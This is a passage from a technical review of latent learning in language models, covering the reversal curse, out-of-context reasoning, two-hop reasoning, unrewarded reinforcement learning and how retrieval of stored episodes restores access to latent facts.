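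Large diffusion models often fail when a question reverses or rewords a fact they were trained on. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, on sentences of the form "A's parent is B". The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 46.7% on "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% on "Whose parent is B?". Accuracy was only 24.5% even on "Whose child is A?", which keeps the trained direction and changes only the wording.

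He et al. attribute the failure to three causes: the model restores long names piece by piece, the data give only one direction, and nothing in the data links a relation to its inverse. Their method hides whole names at once and adds some reversed and relational examples. When training included the same form of question, the method raised the two reversed scores only to 49.8% and 26.3%. Their second training stage may be part of the problem, because it hid only the answers to forward questions and so never required the model to predict A.

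### The identity bridge

The other proposal keeps ordinary next-token prediction. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds *identity bridge* sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they can still help because they change which set of weights gradient descent converges to.

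The theory differs from Zhu and colleagues' 2024 analysis, in which each cell of the score table could change independently. In a real transformer, the table is a product of two trained matrices. In the setting that Ma and colleagues analysed, gradient descent on such a product tends towards a table with a small *nuclear norm*, a measure of size that tends to be smaller for tables with few independent patterns.

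In a simplified example with one couple, training requires scores of 1 for A→A, B→B and A→B, and leaves the score b for B→A free. The nuclear norm of this two-by-two table is about 2.24 if b is 0, and it reaches its minimum of 2 when b is 1. The table with the smallest norm that fits the training data therefore includes the reversed fact. Without the identity sentences (A→A and B→B), only A→B has to be 1, and the norm is smallest when b is 0.

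The proof is for a one-layer transformer with fixed, equal attention to each input token. It also assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband", which builds the opposition between the two relations into the model from the start. A pretrained language model may have learned a similar relationship between the vectors, but probably not an exact one.

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples. The model answered none of the reversed questions when trained on the forward facts alone, and about half when the bridge was added. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work as a bridge here. The successful version used a question about "the wife of Alice's husband", with "Alice" as the answer, and repeated each forward fact six times.

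This version makes Alice a prediction target, as Coda-Forno and colleagues' results would suggest. But no training sentence requires the model to predict Alice from Bob. To answer "The wife of Bob is?", the model has to connect Bob with "Alice's husband", so this is a better candidate for real latent learning than training on reversed copies.

The method is fragile. Training on the sentence about Alice's husband also rewards the model for copying whatever name is in the question, so it answers that Bob's wife is Bob. The model learned this shortcut much faster than the reversals and never fully lost it. Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the names. It was near 100% when each "name" was a single-token number, about 50% for two-token names, and 10% for three-token names.

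### Names and the entities behind them

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Boshi Wang and Huan Sun found a similar effect of names in models trained from scratch. They first gave every entity its own trainable vector, so the network never had to read a name. Standard transformers then learned to reverse facts with no special objective. These models scored between 0.81 and 0.975 on reversals missing from the training data, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first.

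This seems to contradict the score table, but the table doesn't account for shared vectors. If the network uses the same vector to predict B and to read B, training on "A's wife is B" can change how the network later responds to B. The 2024 theory excludes this effect because it either fixes the vectors or treats the table's entries as free parameters.

One vector per entity can't be the full explanation, because entities in the simple reversals benchmark were also single tokens and the networks there scored close to zero. Wang and Sun used more entities (at least 2,500), trained for three million steps, and had the network predict only the last entity of each fact. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

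When Wang and Sun gave the entities two-part names, with each part shared by ten entities, accuracy fell to 0.0%. They suggest two reasons. First, a network represents an entity in its early layers when it reads the name but in its late layers when it is about to produce the name, and nothing in training links the two representations. Second, similar names activate overlapping parts of the network, so an update about one entity disturbs what the network has stored about another.

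Wang and Sun built a network that predicts the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. It learned to reverse facts well when it was shallow, but got worse with more layers and with more overlap between names. Adding a memory layer that gives each name nearly its own slot restored much of the lost performance. They argue that masking and reversed data work around the problem without solving it, because the two directions still don't form one piece of knowledge. But their design depends on knowing in advance where in the network the entities are represented, and on every name belonging to exactly one entity, which is rarely true of ordinary text.

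## What learning in the weights does carry over

Networks sometimes use what is stored in their weights to answer questions they never trained on. Some of these answers come from statistical regularities and don't require the specific fact that implies them. Others are harder to explain this way, and they limit how broadly the claim of a latent learning gap applies.

### Guessing by association

The third benchmark that Lampinen and colleagues used, called semantic structure, is closer to ordinary text than codebooks or simple reversals. They adapted it from an earlier study of fine-tuned models, but this time they trained the networks from scratch. The data consist of 11,000 documents about 1,100 entities, which belong to a tree of categories. Each test question has 64 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 1.6% of the time. There are four kinds of question:

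- rephrasings, which put a trained fact in other words but keep its order;
- reversals;
- syllogisms, which take two logical steps;
- category holdouts, where the training text gives only the parent of a category and the network has to infer the rest.

The training data always contain the facts that imply the answer, but a network may be able to find the answer without them. Suppose that all birds in the data have wings, and that the text calls eagles birds but never mentions their wings. A network could combine "eagles are birds" with "birds have wings", or it could rely on the resemblance between eagles and other birds. Eagles appear in much the same sentences as sparrows and owls, so training gives all three similar internal representations. Whatever makes "wings" likely after "sparrows have" then makes it likely after "eagles have" too. Relying on resemblance works for typical members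 of a category but fails for exceptions, since it leads the network to predict just as strongly that penguins fly.

Lampinen and colleagues made two versions of the benchmark to measure how much such associative cues help. One kept the cues, and the other weakened them by taking the tests and the wrong answers from the same branch of the tree. For example, if all 64 options fit birds, the resemblance between eagles and birds no longer helps to pick the right one.

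The ordinary transformers did fairly well when the cues were strong, even on reversals. Weakening the cues lowered their scores and also those of networks that had relevant training documents in the context, which suggests that even the networks with documents had been relying partly on resemblance. The advantage of having the documents became clearer with weaker cues but stayed modest.

A high score on reversal tests is therefore weak evidence that a network has reversed the facts it learned. Ordinary text is full of regularities like the one about birds, so language models will often be right about things they never read. The gap should matter most for arbitrary facts, such as who somebody's dentist is, because these can't be inferred from knowledge about similar people.

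### The chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, studied what they call *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model uses facts from its training that the prompt refers to only indirectly. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their answers, and then prompted it to answer as one of them.

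After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time, up from 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed this difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Examples of other chatbots doing their tasks helped only when there were paraphrases too. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but they were much worse at following them. Similarly, networks in the codebooks experiment could recite a codebook but could not use all of it to encode.

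In a harder version, the model was prompted to answer as the AI assistant of a company called Latent. The facts that Latent had made Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German appeared in separate training documents, so the model had to combine them. The best model scored 9% across all seven tasks. With one prompt, however, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

This looks like latent learning. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the scores are low, which is true. They also reply that associations may be enough to reveal the answer, even if it takes several of them, but this is less convincing. A model can guess that eagles have wings without using any particular sentence about eagles, but it can get from "Pangolin" to "German" only through the specific sentences that connect them. If a chain of such links counts as association, then association can do some of what the latent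 learning gap is supposed to rule out.

Another experiment by Berglund and colleagues shows how much it mattered which descriptions the models were trained on. They fine-tuned two sets of LLaMA-7B models on the chatbot descriptions, but left out everything about Pangolin for one set. They then used reinforcement learning to train both sets to write film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to 1 point and a review in German earned 10, but the prompt was in English and didn't mention German. After 500 updates, the models that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time. The other models never discovered the larger reward. As with Blodgett's rats, information learned without reward made learning much faster once a reward was available.

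Still, answering in German is easy for the model. GPT-3 could already write German, and once the first few words of an answer are in German, the rest tends to be too. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar tasks would be a harder test.

### Running a program from memory

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the source code of short Python functions with invented names, then asked them what a function returns for a given number, without showing the code. One function, Blaankle, doubles its input and returns the absolute value, so it returns 6 for −3.

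For 100 functions, the training data contained the code and 30 worked examples each. For another 100, they contained only the code. Cook and colleagues tried two training orders:

- In the "proactive" order, the model first trains on the code and examples of the first 100 functions, then on the code of the other 100.
- In the "retroactive" order, it first trains on the code of all 200, then on the worked examples for the first 100.

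When trained in the proactive order, Qwen3-14B gave the right result 37% of the time for functions it had never seen used. It scored zero before training, and either stage alone brought little or no improvement.

Resemblance can't explain this result well, because the names are arbitrary and knowing what other functions return doesn't reveal what this one does to a particular number. The experiment also fits the formal definition of latent learning, because the model learned from other examples how to run functions but was never trained to run the ones in the test. Cook and colleagues call the result a form of latent learning.

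The ability is unreliable, and models did better with the code in the context. They were also more accurate when they could write out intermediate steps, which may help partly by bringing the function back into the context. But they got some answers right without any written steps. In a second experiment, models trained on the rules of invented grammars wrote sentences that followed those rules far more often than random strings of words would, again without intermediate text.

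The codebooks benchmark also tests whether a network can apply a definition from its weights, but networks scored close to zero on it. Varied prompts were essential in the two-stage training by Cook and colleagues, just as paraphrases were for Pangolin. The codebook definitions had no such variety, and those networks had no pretraining on code. Either difference could explain the contrast, and no experiment has separated them. The order of training is probably not the main reason. When Cook and colleagues mixed all the data into a single stage, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did worse at first, but it came close to the two-stage result when each function's code appeared often enough, with varied prompts around it.

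### Two facts from separate documents

A *two-hop question* requires two facts, and the first identifies the subject of the second. To answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?", a model needs the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing. Hay is the "bridge" between the two facts.

A model can correctly answer a question about a real person without doing the reasoning the question is meant to test. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because her name often appears near that country's, or because it is a common answer. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in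 training.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the people and towns. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on both facts about 693 couples, in separate documents and 30 wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers. On questions about the other 243, the models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, although they could recall the individual facts and did well when they could write out the intermediate step. The researchers could measure the probability of the correct answer in two of the models, and it was no higher than that of a random answer from the test set.

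The result changed when only the first fact was invented. For example, Llama 3 8B was trained on the fact that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. It already knew the creator of Scala from pretraining. Averaged over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. That is roughly a third of the achievable score, since it could answer only about 65% of the second questions on their own. The model had no shortcut from a fictional woman to the creator of Scala, so this is good evidence that a model can combine a newly trained fact with an older one.

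Experiments on small networks suggest why networks can combine some facts but not others. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on single facts and some two-hop questions. They then tested it on new combinations of facts, grouped by whether each fact had appeared in any two-hop question during training.

| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Result on new questions |
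|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right after long training |
| No | Yes | Improves later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The second row is a success for latent learning, because the network had practised the first fact only on its own. The third row shows the limit. According to Zhang and colleagues, the lower layers identify the bridge, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. But when the network learns a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look that fact up. The failures largely disappeared when they made the network run the same four layers twice, which made the facts stored there available for both steps.

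Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a related mismatch in fine-tuned language models. A model fine-tuned on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan can state that fact, but when asked for the head of state of her country, it often still names the one from her old country. Shi examined the model's internal activity at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". In the layers used for the second step, going from the country to its head of state, this activity was no closer to the model's normal representation of Japan than before fine-tuning. Replacing it with that representation raised one model's accuracy from 21–28% to about 54%. The model could still take the second step, but fine-tuning had not supplied the new fact in a form that this step could use.

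Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the model's representation of phrases such as "the country of citizenship of [this woman]" towards its normal representation of Japan. On the questions from Balesni and colleagues with invented people and real entities, Llama-3-8B got 17% right after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with the extra term. The ceiling was its score of 67% when the question named the real entity directly. The method used no two-hop examples. On another benchmark, 75% of the questions referred to the bridge in a phrase absent from the training, and the method worked as well on these as on the rest.

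Newer models do considerably better with facts from pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a post from January 2026, describes tests with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. This shows that a large model can combine facts from its weights in one step. It is weaker evidence about latent learning, because web text may have given the model practice in using these facts in many ways.

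The two-hop results don't fit the reply about associative cues, at least where the people are invented. The reply about low scores fits better, but Shi's results suggest that the scores are low partly because of how ordinary fine-tuning stores a fact, and that they are not a fixed limit on what weights can do.

### Training without reward

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, make the most direct claim that language models learn latently. They based their experiment on Blodgett's and Tolman's, training models first without reward and then with it.

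Their starting point is a common reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes a group of G answers to a question, and a program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, here for a correct result. The method then calculates an *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer is than the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

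Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the unrewarded phase, Xiong and colleagues set every advantage to 1, so training reinforced right and wrong answers alike. They kept the method's cap on each update and its penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Llama 3.1 8B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 9.4 to 22.3 in the unrewarded phase. Adding reward afterwards raised it to 41.3, compared with 40.6 for the same model trained with reward throughout. All six models in the mathematics experiments showed the same pattern, with final leads of 0.4 to 3.1 points.

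The final lead is much less impressive than the late-fed rats' sudden improvement. For Llama 8B, it depends on two extra correct answers on the 30-question AIME24 test. Without them, the model trained with reward throughout would have been slightly ahead. The scores also come from the point in training with the best average on these same benchmarks, which makes small differences even less reliable.

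The gain without reward is large, but it probably doesn't reflect new mathematical knowledge. Most of it came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where the score rose from 23.0 to 64.4. The model got no feedback in this phase on which answers were right, so it must have become more reliable at something it could already do.

One possible explanation is that the formula favours short answers. The version of GRPO that Xiong and colleagues give divides each answer's contribution by its length |oᵢ|, so with every advantage at 1, the average first update on a batch raises the expected value of 1/|oᵢ|. Without that division, raising the probability of every sampled answer equally would have no effect on average, because the model already produces its likely answers more often and probabilities have to add up to 1. A model that tended to ramble or run out of space could improve a lot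 from favouring short answers, without learning any mathematics. Xiong and colleagues instead prove that performance can't get worse, but their proof assumes that the model's sampling already favours better tokens, which is much of what needs explaining.

Even if the gains have a more interesting cause, the experiment tests a different ability from the one that Lampinen and colleagues say is missing. The model practises mathematics problems without reward, then practises the same kind of problem with reward, and is then tested on mathematics. The first phase contains nothing that is irrelevant to the task at the time and useful only for a later one. This may count as latent learning under the older definition, learning without reward, but so would all next-token prediction. The film-review experiment with Pangolin is closer to the rats in the maze, because the fact about German was irrelevant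 to reviewing films until German was rewarded.

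## How retrieved episodes restore the use of latent information

Ordinary transformers failed the latent tests on codebooks and simple reversals even though they could recall the facts they needed and could use those facts when given them in context. An obvious remedy is to put the facts back into the context. Lampinen and colleagues did this with *oracle retrieval*, in which the researchers, not the network, choose what to retrieve and always include something useful.

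### Oracle retrieval step by step

The memory consists of whole documents from the training data. Before the network trains on a document, the training program selects three to seven others, depending on the benchmark. At least one contains information relevant to the current document, and the rest are random distractors. The program puts them all in front of the current document to form one long sequence. To make room, Lampinen and colleagues raised the maximum length from 256 tokens to 2,048 for codebooks, and from 32 to 128 for simple reversals. They used the same procedure in testing.

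If R stands for the retrieved documents and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens of the current one, the training loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | R, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The training loss is summed only over the current document, so the network isn't penalized for failing to predict the retrieved text. Networks with and without retrieval are therefore trained to predict the same number of tokens in the same number of steps. If the loss included the retrieved text, the network with retrieval might do better simply because it had more practice predicting the facts. The comparison still isn't fully equal, because the network with retrieval reads several times as much text at each step.

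The retrieved text adds nothing to the loss directly, but it still affects how the weights change. The probability of each token in the current document depends on how the network processes R, so the gradient of L includes the effect each weight has on L through that processing. If the network represents a retrieved codebook without clearly encoding which output goes with each input symbol, its predictions for the current document will be worse, and the gradient will push the weights towards a clearer representation. The network can therefore get better at reading retrieved documents without memorising them.

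### From the identifier to the encoded output

Suppose codebook 7 maps "fish" to B and "moon" to Q, and that both pairs are latent. In the test, the network receives the identifier of codebook 7 and the string "fish moon fish", and the correct output is B Q B.

With oracle retrieval, the input might also contain the definition of codebook 7 and some documents from other codebooks. All codebooks use the same 40 input symbols, so the definition of codebook 212 contains "fish" as well, perhaps paired with T. To get the first output symbol right, the network has to

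1. match the identifier in the current document with the same identifier in one of the retrieved documents;
2. find "fish" in the definition that follows that identifier, not in the definition of codebook 212;
3. give a high probability to the symbol paired with it, which is B.

The same procedure then gives Q for "moon" and B for the second "fish". The network may not carry out the steps separately, but it needs to combine the same information. It can encode "fish" even though the word never appeared in an encoding with codebook 7, because it was trained on the same kind of lookup with many other pairs.

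In the formal sketch, the hard condition depends on p(f(x′, t′) | x′, t′). Retrieval puts the original experience x back in front and changes this to

p(f(x′, t′) | x, x′, t′)

This is the third condition in the Plato example, where the reversed question is asked with the sentence in the context, except that the network also has to ignore the distractors. The training loss didn't contain this exact probability either, but it contained many similar ones, in which a definition came before an encoding.

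Lampinen and colleagues suggest a reason why networks use information more flexibly in context than from their weights. Storing one of the codebooks' 163,840 pairs in the weights improves predictions for a single codebook, whereas learning to look up pairs improves them for every codebook defined in the context. Training therefore favours a general procedure for using the context, which works just as well for pairs that no encoding has used. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) likewise calls latent generalisation in context "highly robust".

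The simple reversals require more than a lookup. For example, the network may have to complete "fep are meeker than" using a retrieved document that contains "dax are fiercer than fep". It has to find "fep" at the end of the retrieved sentence, take the answer from the beginning, and recognise that the two relations are opposites.

Searching backwards like this can be hard even when all the information is in the context. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), a model had to follow a chain of lookups through a table in its input. It learned the task almost perfectly when the table listed the inverse relation explicitly, so that it could find each item on the left of a line and read the answer on the right. With the same amount of training, it made little progress when it had to find the item on the right and give the one on the left. Reversing a fact in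 context therefore seems to be a skill that a network has to learn, and retrieval can only help a network that has learned it.

### Results on codebooks and simple reversals

With oracle retrieval, the networks did very well on the latent tests of both benchmarks, where ordinary transformers had scored close to zero. The difference was far larger than the variation between runs.

On the remaining tests, the two kinds of network did about equally well. Both could recite the codebooks, encode new strings with pairs they had practised, and complete the forward versions of the facts. Retrieval helped only where the weights contained the fact but the network couldn't use it, as expected if the problem is accessing the fact rather than memorising it.

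The oracle always retrieves the definition or the forward fact, so these scores are closer to an upper limit on what retrieval can achieve with such a network than to a forecast for a working system. They don't show how well a network would do if it had to find the relevant document itself.

### Ruling out other explanations

Retrieval gives the network more documents per training step, longer and more varied contexts, and some relevant text. To see which of these the benefit depends on, Lampinen and colleagues ran *ablations*, which repeat an experiment with one ingredient removed or changed.

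Retrieval may help only because it acts like a larger batch. The gradient passes through the network's processing of the retrieved documents, so they could affect the weights even though the network isn't trained to predict them. If so, an ordinary network should do as well when its batches contain a similar amount of text.

The larger batches described earlier didn't have this effect, although those networks had the advantage of learning to predict all of the extra tokens. In a larger batch, two related documents can contribute to the same update, but the network can't use one to predict the other. Retrieval allows this because it puts both documents in the same context.

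The benefit might also come from variety. A fact that appears after many different texts could be stored more robustly in the weights, much as paraphrases helped GPT-3 act on the descriptions of invented chatbots. If variety were enough, the topic of the retrieved documents wouldn't matter.

When Lampinen and colleagues retrieved only irrelevant documents for the simple reversals, both in training and at test time, the networks didn't generalise to the missing reversals at all and did slightly worse on the forward facts. The benefit of retrieval is therefore unlikely to come from longer inputs or the extra computation they require, since the irrelevant documents lengthened the input too. They didn't repeat the test on codebooks, but irrelevant documents probably wouldn't help there, because they don't contain the pairs that the network needs.

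Neither ablation covers a network that has relevant documents during training but not at test time. Such training might have moved the latent facts into the weights in a usable form, so that the network would no longer need retrieval.

In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) used a similar method and showed that this is plausible. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate strings in five steps, each with its own phrasebook of rules for replacing pairs of characters. During training, the context contained the rules needed for each string, minus a random 20% each time, but the model was not trained to predict these rules. The model learned to translate perfectly with no rules in its context, and needed about a tenth as many examples as a model trained without the phrasebooks.

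However, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora also found that the model stored a rule in its weights only if leaving the rule out made its training predictions worse. A latent codebook pair doesn't meet this condition when the network is encoding, because no encoding in training uses the pair. Their result suggests that "fish becomes B" would still have to be in the context at test time. To check this, one could train networks with oracle retrieval and then test them without the retrieved documents.

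In another ablation, reported in the June 2026 version of the study, Lampinen and colleagues varied how many memories they retrieved while keeping the dataset the same size. Test performance fell as they retrieved more. Evidently, a network can fail to use the relevant document in its context if it has to pick it out from too many others.

### Learning to use the context

Oracle retrieval works well only if the training data also contain documents in which using context helps the model without retrieval. In the simple reversals, these documents pair a fact with its reversal. In the codebooks benchmark, they give a definition and then an encoding.

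Lampinen and colleagues removed such documents but kept oracle retrieval in both training and testing. The network always had a relevant document in its context, yet its accuracy on the latent tests was only about 12% for reversals and 6% for codebooks.

| Training | Missing reversals | Latent codebook pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Retrieval, without practice inside single documents | About 12% | About 6% |
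| Retrieval, with practice inside single documents | Very good | Very good |

These networks did well on the other tests, so their low scores don't mean that training had failed altogether. The low scores were also better than chance. The networks had learned something about using retrieved documents, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

Retrieval didn't itself provide the practice in using context. This is surprising at first, because when the program puts a definition of codebook 7 before an encoding that uses it, the network has almost the same information as in a document that contains both. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that learning to use context within an example supports learning to use it across examples, but their experiments don't show how.

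A likely explanation is that the network can lower its loss in two ways. It can look up "tree becomes R" in the retrieved definition, or it can memorise the pair in its weights, because the training encodings use the pair repeatedly. Once memorisation gives R a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of R is only 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. This leaves almost no gradient for learning the lookup, which the network will later need for the latent pairs.

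Looking something up in a retrieved document also takes two skills. The network has to find the right document among the distractors and apply what it contains. Each skill lowers the loss only when the network also has the other. A network that starts with neither therefore gains little from partial progress on one, and meanwhile it is memorising the answers.

A document that contains both a definition and an encoding makes this easier. Its only definition is always the right one and always in the same place, so the network can learn to apply definitions before it learns to search for them. Once it can apply them, finding the right document among several is immediately useful. The network can still memorise the pairs in these documents, so this explanation also requires it to learn the lookup before memorisation makes the lookup unnecessary. Measuring both abilities at intervals during training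 would be a good way to test this.

The experiment by Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora supports the idea that a model has to learn to use context before the main training. They first taught their model to translate with phrasebooks in its context, using new random phrasebooks for every example so that memorising them was useless. When they skipped this preparation, putting phrasebooks in the context during the main training no longer helped. Putting wrong rules in the context didn't help either, which agrees with the result for irrelevant documents.

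Evidence from more practical tasks suggests that training can also weaken this ability. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four language models on translation and on turning questions into database queries or other formal commands. They put up to five solved examples in the context and varied how they chose them:

- With random examples, the models' use of context declined steadily during training. In the end, they gained little even from a close match to the current problem. On such problems, they often did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples.
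- With only the most similar examples, the models continued to use the context, but they learned less of the task in their weights and were more inclined to copy an answer whether or not it fitted.
- With a mixture, the models did well both with and without a close match. In part of this training, the context contained one related example among several random ones.

Malu and colleagues explain the first result by saying that a model has no reason to learn to use related examples if it never sees any. This fits the failure with irrelevant documents in the simple reversals. The third result suggests that the distractors in oracle retrieval may do some good in training, because the network has to judge which document matters. (The comparison is loose, because these were pretrained models and the researchers tested them on translation and similar tasks, not on latent facts.)

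The need for practice may also explain why retrieval helped so little on the semantic structure benchmark, which covers birds and other categories. Its documents don't contain clean examples of a statement followed by another that the network can infer from it. Lampinen and colleagues think that the networks therefore never became good at using context. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding such examples to see whether retrieval helped more.

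The small gain may have other causes. Some questions on this benchmark are syllogisms, which need two facts, and a single relevant document may contain only one of them. Associations also help the networks that lack retrieval, which leaves less room for improvement. But the gain stayed modest even with weaker associations, so associations can't fully explain it.

Large language models probably start out better at using context than these small networks. Ordinary text often introduces a person or a term and then refers back to it, so training on web text gives a model a lot of practice. But Malu and colleagues found that fine-tuning without examples also made models worse at using closely related examples. Retrieval could therefore help a model fine-tuned on a narrow task less than it would have helped the original model.

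### Whether this only restates that retrieval helps

Developers had been adding retrieved documents to the input of language models for years before this study, and they knew that it improved the answers. One could object that the experiments confirm this on artificial data, with the added advantage of an oracle, and that it is unsurprising that a network given the definition of codebook 7 encodes better than one without it.

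Lampinen and colleagues largely anticipate this. They concede that "at some level" their point just restates the usefulness of retrieval-augmented generation, but argue that latent learning helps explain why retrieval is useful and how current AI differs from natural intelligence. They also point out that earlier studies generally didn't ask which kinds of generalisation need retrieval. In many of those studies, the retrieved text may have contained the answer word for word, and training the model on that text could have worked just as well.

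The second part of the reply is stronger because the results support it. Both kinds of network were trained on the facts, and those without retrieval could recite them. If retrieval had only supplied missing knowledge, it should have helped on the forward questions too, but the difference was concentrated in the latent tests. The general claim that retrieval helps doesn't predict this pattern, nor does it predict that retrieval will mostly fail without practice within single documents. The experiments don't test the study's claims about natural intelligence, since none involves an animal or a person.

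A related objection is that retrieval avoids the problem instead of solving it. Jeon and colleagues, who studied why masked diffusion models escape the reversal curse, call answering a reversed question from a fact in the prompt "a different problem" from answering it from the weights. The objection is correct about the weights. The retrieval experiments don't show that the network has stored "fep are meeker than dax", and the network would probably fail again without the memory.

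Whether this counts against Lampinen and colleagues depends on what is supposed to learn, the weights alone or the whole system. They claim only that a system with both weights and an episodic memory can use its past experience more flexibly, not that retrieval repairs the weights. Under their definition, such a system learns latently, because it keeps the whole document without knowing which parts will matter and works out the implication when a later task requires it. But this ability comes mostly from a store that keeps everything, and Jeon and colleagues are right that a model won't always have the relevant fact in its context.

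## Finding the right episode in practice

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that oracle retrieval avoids the difficult problem of finding the relevant document. In practice, a system can use latent information only if it can pick out the right experience from the many that might be relevant. Most of the evidence on how well systems do this comes from assistants that must remember long conversations.

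### A memory system step by step

The original retrieval-augmented generation system, by Lewis and colleagues, had two parts that most later systems share. A retriever scores stored documents against a question, and a generator answers with a document in its context. The system combined the answers it got from several documents z, weighted by the retriever's scores:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(z | question) × p(answer | question, z)

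If the retriever gives the one useful document a probability near zero, that document will hardly affect the output, however well the generator could have used it. Many later systems put the best-scoring documents into the context together, so a document that ranks too low to be included contributes nothing.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, describe a plain modern version called RAW-RAG. It works in four steps:

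1. **Writing.** The system cuts the dated conversation into overlapping windows of 256 tokens and stores the text unchanged.
2. **Indexing.** An embedding model turns each window into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. **Selecting.** The system turns the question into a vector q and compares it with each window's vector m by cosine similarity, q·m / (‖q‖ ‖m‖). It keeps the 128 closest windows. A second model, the reranker, then reads the question alongside each of these and picks the best 15.
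4. **Reading.** A language model receives the question and the 15 windows, about 3,800 tokens in all, and writes the answer.

Latent information can get lost at every step. Many systems store facts or summaries written by a language model instead of the raw text, and these may omit the detail that matters later. Indexing happens before the question is asked, and a single vector has to represent the whole window, so a passing remark may barely affect it. The reranker could detect an indirect connection, but it only receives windows similar enough to the question to reach the final 128. The language model may then receive the right window and not use it. *Harness the Memory* (2026) points out that long-running agents also update, merge and delete memories, which can lose more information.

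### When the question doesn't resemble the episode

Reversed questions are easy for such a system. Completing "fep are meeker than" requires the sentence "dax are fiercer than fep", and both contain "fep". Each entity appears in about 80 training facts on average, but the relation words narrow the search. The codebooks are easier still. About half of the training documents for each codebook contain its definition, so even a random pick among those with the right identifier would often succeed. For these two benchmarks, an ordinary search could probably come close to guaranteed retrieval.

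An episode is much harder to find when its relevance depends on knowledge that neither it nor the query mentions. Suppose a user mentions owning a cat and asks weeks later whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, so the first remark should change the answer, but the question doesn't mention pets or poison.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, built a benchmark of 125 such cases. They inserted each personal fact into a long simulated conversation, which continued for 38 more sessions. They then asked for the fact directly, followed by a question whose answer depended on it. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers in every set-up. For systems that used an embedding model, the table gives results with the larger of two.

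| Set-up | Direct question right | Fact reached the context for the indirect question | Indirect question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers put the fact in the context | – | 100% | 84.0% |
| Plain search over raw text | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| MemoryOS, the best of six memory systems | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| A-RAG, an agent that can search repeatedly | 93.6% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Short profile, always in the context | 98.4% | – | 68.8% |

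The systems had stored the facts and could find them on request, and the model knew enough to apply them, but retrieval failed on the indirect questions. Plain search scored higher on those questions than its 6.4% retrieval rate would allow if every correct answer required the fact, so some answers probably got credit for general warnings.

Searching repeatedly didn't help. A-RAG could take up to fifteen steps, but each search still returned text that resembled the query. Even the query "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?" doesn't resemble a note about a cat, so the agent would have to think of cats by itself and then search for "cat". A larger embedding model brought the fact into the context more often in all six memory systems, but never in more than 12% of cases.

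Li and colleagues chose their cases to be hard for similarity search. They generated 1,000 candidates and discarded 700 because the fact and the question were too obviously alike, even though they had told the generating models not to name the fact in the question. The benchmark therefore measures how badly search does when the question contains no cue to the fact, but not how often such questions come up in ordinary use.

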